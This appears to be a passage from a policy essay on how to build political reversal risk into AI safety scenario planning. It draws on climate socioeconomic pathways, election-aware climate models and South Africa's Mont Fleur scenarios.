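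Federal law on advanced AI is harder to predict. The day after the vote, Hashim expected Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. With as many as 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need at least 11 to override him, as well as help from Republicans in the House. Hashim thought defeat might persuade Trump to sign such a law, but Trump's remarks on 19 November make that look less likely.

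### When a reversal changes the choice of plan

Politics can affect how well a plan works without affecting which plan is best. Suppose a government is choosing between two plans for making AI safer. Under Plan X, it spends years building a strict licensing system for developers. Plan Y relies on voluntary testing, which does less good but which most companies would continue under any president. The following scores are invented:

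| Plan | Score if policy continues | Score if a government reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 |

In an exercise that assumes policy will continue, X scores 10 and Y scores 6. After a reversal, X scores 0 and Y scores 5. If the probability of a reversal is *r*, the expected score of X is 10 × (1 − *r*), and the expected score of Y is 6 × (1 − *r*) + 5 × *r*, or 6 − *r*. X has the higher expected score only if 10 − 10*r* is greater than 6 − *r*, so *r* must be less than 4/9, or about 44 percent.

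| Chance of reversal | Expected score of X | Expected score of Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.9 | X |
| 30% | 7.0 | 5.7 | X |
| 44.4% | 5.6 | 5.6 | Equal |
| 60% | 4.0 | 5.4 | Y |

If the chance of reversal is 30 percent, leaving politics out doesn't change the choice, although it makes X look better than it is. At 60 percent, leaving politics out leads the government to choose X and give up 1.4 points. To use this test, a planner only needs to judge whether the chance of reversal is clearly above or below 44 percent.

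Now suppose X is harder to undo, perhaps because Congress has written it into law, and still scores 7 after a reversal. X then beats Y whether policy continues (10 to 6) or is reversed (7 to 5). A hostile president would still lower X's score by 3 points, but X would be the better choice however likely a reversal was, so politics can be left out of the exercise when comparing these two plans.

The chance of reversal has to include changes of course between elections. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an election leads to a reversal and, independently, a 25 percent chance that a sitting president changes his mind. Either risk alone would leave X ahead. The chance that policy survives both is 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5 percent, so the chance of reversal is 47.5 percent and Y becomes the better plan. Chip policy in 2025 suggests that the second risk can be as serious as the first. Nvidia took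 a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip after the government restricted it that April, between elections.

Another way to deal with the risk is to wait, if possible, for an election that will settle whether policy continues, then choose X after a favourable result and Y after an unfavourable one. The government's expected score is then 10 × (1 − *r*) + 5 × *r*, or 10 − 5*r*. When *r* is 4/9, waiting raises the score from 5.6 to 7.8. When *r* is 5 percent, waiting raises it only from 9.5 to 9.75, and even a short delay could lower the score by more than that gain if AI is advancing quickly.

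## What climate modelling and political scenarios show about including politics

To choose between Plan X and Plan Y, planners need a rough idea of how likely a government is to reverse its policy. AI planners have little practice at estimating this, but people in other fields have tried to include politics in their scenarios. Climate researchers have mostly used numbers, while a group of South Africans, some of whom were preparing to govern, used stories in 1991 and 1992.

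### Five worlds without a climate policy

Climate researchers share five scenarios of social change, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) present them in *The roads ahead* as stories about population, education, economies, institutions and technology during this century. They worked backwards from two outcomes: how hard it is for a society to cut emissions (mitigation) and how hard it is to cope with a changing climate (adaptation). With the help of experts, they chose social trends that would lead to each combination of the two.

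| Pathway | Beliefs and politics | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Growing commitment to development goals and environmental limits | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Trends stay close to historical patterns | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Resurgent nationalism and worries about security | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4, inequality | A small elite holds more of the power, even in democracies | Easier | Harder |
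| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Faith in markets and technology | Harder | Easier |

The pathways include policies on matters such as trade and education but no climate policy. Researchers add climate policy separately so they can test the same policy in several societies, as British officials can with the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios. But O'Neill and colleagues did include in the pathways the beliefs that affect which policies a society will accept, and these beliefs differ between pathways.

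Ideology matters most in SSP3. Nationalism makes countries focus on their own energy and food supplies, put up trade barriers and neglect international institutions, and several regions become more authoritarian. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this could begin with economic trouble that turns people against globalisation, or with a regional conflict that draws in larger powers. When Riahi and colleagues (2017) combined the pathways with climate targets, none of their models could limit warming to about 2°C in SSP3. A difference in beliefs had put the target out of reach, even though no political party appears in the scenario.

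The pathways are less useful for studying a change of government. Nationalism shapes SSP3 for the whole century, so the scenario doesn't include a country that elects nationalists in 2030 and replaces them in 2034. The narratives also describe large world regions, where a single country's election would hardly be visible.

### The criticism that models left out politics

Researchers use the pathways in integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with economics to estimate what a policy would cost and achieve. In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021) criticise these models for treating people as rational optimisers and ignoring the trade-offs politicians face. A carbon tax may be the best policy in a model because it is efficient, but a planned rise in France's fuel tax helped set off large protests in 2018, and the government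 backed down. Many politicians now prefer rules such as fuel-economy standards, whose costs voters notice less.

Peng and colleagues list eight political insights that modellers could use, including public opinion, trust in institutions and the competence of government. They rate the quality of government as useful to include but difficult to encode. They also warn that large additions can make it hard to tell what is driving a model's results, and that changing a model is worth the effort only if it helps someone make a decision.

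In 2020 Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues tried to quantify governance in *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity*. They gave each country a score from 0 to 1, the average of six indicators such as political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption. Using data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015, they estimated how the score varied with income, higher education and the gap in schooling between men and women. They then projected governance using the existing projections for those three factors in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). In 2050, 30 percent of people live under weak governance in SSP3, and almost nobody does in SSP1.

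This index would add little to an AI exercise. Rich countries such as Germany and Japan score about the same in every pathway, and most AI exercises are about rich or powerful countries. The score also measures how well a government works, and a competent government could either restrain AI or speed it up. Andrijevic and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, "scenario optimism". No country's development goes backwards even in SSP3, although Syria's recent history shows how quickly a state can collapse.

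### Moore and colleagues' 100,000 futures

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which public opinion changes policy, policy changes emissions, and both policy and the warming climate can change opinion. Most climate modellers instead choose a policy and feed it into the model.

Eight feedbacks connect the parts. The team proposed candidates at a four-day workshop and then checked them against research in fields from psychology to law. They include:

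- **Social conformity.** People move towards the opinions common in their social circle.
- **Perception of the climate.** Unusual warmth can increase support for action, but people get used to it, and opponents may discount it.
- **Political interests.** A policy can create industries that lobby to keep it, as happened with wind power in Texas, or provoke established companies to fight the next step.
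- **The expressive force of law.** A new law signals what society approves of, which can change opinion.
- **Falling costs.** Clean technology gets cheaper as people install more of it.

The model divides the public into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutral people. Policy is a single carbon price for the rich countries, and the rest of the world follows after a delay. A setting called status quo bias determines how large a majority it takes to change the price and how quickly the price then moves.

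To find realistic settings, Moore and colleagues ran the opinion and policy parts of their model 20,000 times from 2013 and gave more weight to runs that by 2020 came close to opinion surveys and average carbon prices from nine rich countries. They also used Sweden's long experience with a high carbon price to help estimate how much a price reduces emissions. They then ran the full model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100, each time with different settings, and sorted the results into five clusters.

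| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common path | 48.4% | 2.3°C | Few unusual settings |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8°C | Support spreads quickly, and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0°C | Clean technology stays expensive and ineffective |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1°C | Opinion and institutions change slowly |
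| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6°C | A divided public and unresponsive institutions |

Policy follows the same course in "Technical challenges" as on the most common path, so technology accounts for the extra 0.7°C. Political delay plays a large part in the last two clusters, which make up 5.4 percent of runs but include the hottest outcome. Moore and colleagues examined which of 22 settings best explained the differences between runs, and the important ones included status quo bias, the political interest feedback and how strongly people influence one another's opinions.

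Politics and technology also interact. In one test, too little initial public support meant that no climate policy began, so clean technology never became cheap. When institutions were less responsive, policy needed more initial support to begin. Someone who studied technology alone would have missed this threshold.

The historical data barely narrowed down the political settings, where an AI planner would most want help, though they gave some evidence of status quo bias. The 80-year projection rests on eight years of data on opinion and prices. The prices also leave out regulations such as fuel-economy standards, which Peng and colleagues say politicians often prefer. Each run keeps its settings fixed until 2100, so institutions never become more or less responsive. The shares in the table describe how the model behaves under these assumptions and are poor guides to real odds.

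The model has no parties or elections. Australia, one of the nine countries, abolished its carbon price in 2014 after a change of government, but this only lowers an average in the calibration. A similar model of AI policy would have missed Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, which did not depend on a shift in public opinion.

Some later models are simpler and test none of these numbers. *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (2023) notes that many social-climate models are too complicated to give a good intuition for their behaviour, and studies a small one instead. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) explores how a committed minority could change public opinion. Its settings make opinion tip in about half the runs, so it can illustrate the effects of a tipping point but can't show how likely one is.

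### A climate model with elections

*Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) adds elections to a model of one country's economy. A "green" party introduces an ambitious climate policy, and a "brown" party cancels it. In one version, the green party always governs. In another, the government is decided by a coin toss every four years. In the third, the election result depends on unemployment and global warming.

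With a high carbon tax, warming reaches 1.8°C if the green party always governs, about 3°C if a coin toss decides who governs, and 3.5°C if voters react. Elections add 1.7°C, of which roughly 1.2°C comes from interruptions to the green party's rule and 0.5°C from voters punishing it. The tax raises unemployment to 17.6 percent in its first years, compared with 4.4 percent without it. When the brown party takes over, the economy recovers, demand for electricity grows, and the power company builds fossil-fuel plants that last 60 years.

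Di Benedetto and colleagues also tested a tax on heavy industry alone, combined with a ban on new fossil-fuel plants that the government announces 16 years in advance. Without elections, this combination does about as well as the high carbon tax. With elections, it does better than the carbon tax because it causes less unemployment and the power company starts building green plants before the ban takes effect. A planner comparing the two policies on climate grounds would therefore have a clear reason to prefer the ban only if the model included elections.

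In the model, governments can cancel everything at once, which real ones can rarely do, and voters care only about jobs and the climate. The state can also spend freely without harming the economy, which may make the ban look better than it is. The exact temperatures deserve little trust, but the reason the ban survives elections better is easy to follow and doesn't depend on them.

### Mont Fleur

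The South African exercise, which Scearce and Fulton summarise in their guide, used no equations. Nelson Mandela had left prison in 1990, and talks about ending white minority rule were under way. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, assembled the team of 22, who met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) recounts that the team began with 30 stories about the next decade, cut these to nine by checking whether they were plausible and consistent, and ended with four.

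Three questions separate the four stories:

- Will the talks produce a settlement? If they don't, the result is "Ostrich".
- Will the transition be quick and decisive? If it isn't, the result is "Lame Duck".
- Will the new government's policies be sustainable? If they aren't, the result is "Icarus", the story of overspending and collapse. If they are, the result is "Flight of the Flamingos", the story of slow, shared progress.

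Three yes-or-no questions would make eight scenarios in a full matrix, but here they make only four, because each "no" ends a branch. An AI exercise could include an election in the same way and add only one scenario. Its questions might be whether the United States and China agree on a deal, whether the president who takes office in 2033 keeps it, and whether it lasts long enough for researchers to solve alignment. One of the four scenarios would then be about a deal that an election ends.

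Team members from business, the African National Congress (ANC) and its rival, the Pan Africanist Congress, took part in a personal capacity. They had to persuade one another that a story could happen, whether or not they liked it. A story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa failed that test. The informal setting also let people raise subjects their parties avoided. One ANC member proposed a story about economic growth through repression, modelled on Chile.

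The team agreed to differ on ideology. Some members thought "Flight of the Flamingos" would prepare the way for a more radical left-wing programme, while others expected freer markets. The exercise left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, which Global Business Network considers a weakness. Inkatha agreed to take part in the 1994 election only about a week before voting began.

"Icarus" makes ideology a variable. The team called the approach of the scenario's government "macro-economic populism" and detailed its policies, including food subsidies, price controls and a budget deficit well above 10 percent. The story names no party, but readers could readily guess that it was about the ANC. The ANC couldn't easily dismiss it as an opponent's attack, because two ANC economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, had helped write it.

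In *Learning from Experience*, Kahane (2010) recalls that Manuel and Mboweni presented the scenarios to Mandela and other ANC leaders. Manuel later became finance minister, Mboweni became governor of the central bank, and the ANC government kept tight control of spending. Kahane believes that Mont Fleur helped prevent an economic disaster. But he ran the workshops and his consultancy offers similar exercises, so he has an interest in their success. The outgoing government's finance minister had also given Manuel an alarming briefing on the economy, and Manuel said that no straight line led from Mont Fleur to the later policy.

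Some critics on the South African left say exercises like Mont Fleur steered the ANC away from redistribution. If they are right, Mont Fleur was influential but not neutral. An author who decides which beliefs lead to a crash has taken a position, even if the scenario names no one. An AI exercise in which deregulation always ends in disaster would have the same problem.

Some later South African scenarios were more explicit about party politics. The Institute for Security Studies' *South African scenarios 2024* describes three futures after the ANC's December 2017 leadership conference. In one, "Nation Divided", the party's "traditionalist" camp is in control. So ideology can vary even when the same party stays in office.

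### What AI planners can borrow

Climate modellers have advantages that AI planners lack. Pollsters have asked about global warming since the 1980s, and Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991. Modellers can express much of climate policy as a carbon price, and scientists can measure emissions. AI planners may soon have enough opinion data, since Moore and colleagues used only eight years of surveys. It will be much harder to learn what AI policy achieves. Nobody has measured how much a licensing law reduces the risk of losing control of an AI system, so an AI version of Moore and colleagues' model would rest mostly on guesses.

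Climate policy also develops over a longer period. A model run from 2020 to 2100 covers about 20 American presidential elections, so an average level of political responsiveness may describe them well enough. An AI scenario that ends in 2032 covers only one or two, and each result could matter a great deal. Opinion about AI may also change faster. In Moore and colleagues' calibration, people moved between opinion groups slowly, whereas several American governors reversed their positions on data centres within months in 2026.

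AI scenarios can borrow the feedbacks in climate models more easily than the numbers. AI companies that grow rich under loose rules can spend more on defending them. A licensing system could likewise be defended by its inspectors and by companies that have already paid to comply. The effects of some decisions also outlast the government that made them, as fossil-fuel plants do in Di Benedetto and colleagues' model. If a permissive government lets a company publish a powerful open-weight model, a stricter successor can't recall the copies.

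### Coding beliefs instead of parties

An AI exercise can describe a government by its beliefs, as SSP3 and "Icarus" do, so that a charity or a civil servant doesn't have to name a party. For Plan A, a description would cover much of the relevant politics if it specified whether the government supports binding rules for AI developers and whether it trusts agreements with foreign rivals.

Authors can tie each answer to something observable. For example, a government that supports regulation would require companies to get approval before releasing their most powerful systems. A government that trusts foreign agreements would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres in return for access to China's. The table lists what each kind of government might do if it inherited Plan A in 2033.

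| | Trusts foreign agreements | Distrusts foreign agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Supports regulation** | Keeps the deal and the strict approvals | Leaves the deal but keeps American companies under licence |
| **Opposes regulation** | Keeps the inspections but approves new systems more readily | Ends both, and the race resumes |

A single axis from "for AI safety" to "against AI safety" would miss governments with mixed positions, which make different failures of Plan A more likely. A government that keeps the deal but dislikes regulation is more likely to approve a dangerous system, and one that regulates at home but distrusts China is more likely to let the deal break down.

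Authors can check such codes against the past, much as Moore and colleagues checked their settings. For example, someone might have coded Trump's second administration in January 2025 as opposed to regulation and distrustful of foreign agreements. That coding would fit the revocation of Biden's order and the later instruction to CAISI to guard against foreign regulation. But it would not clearly predict policy on chip exports to China, because a government with those beliefs could either block the sales or profit from them.

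A third question, about willingness to sell advanced technology to a rival, would help only partly. Trump's government kept changing its rules on such sales, so a single answer for the whole term would have been wrong for part of 2025. An exercise that depends on chip policy has to let the answer change during a president's term.
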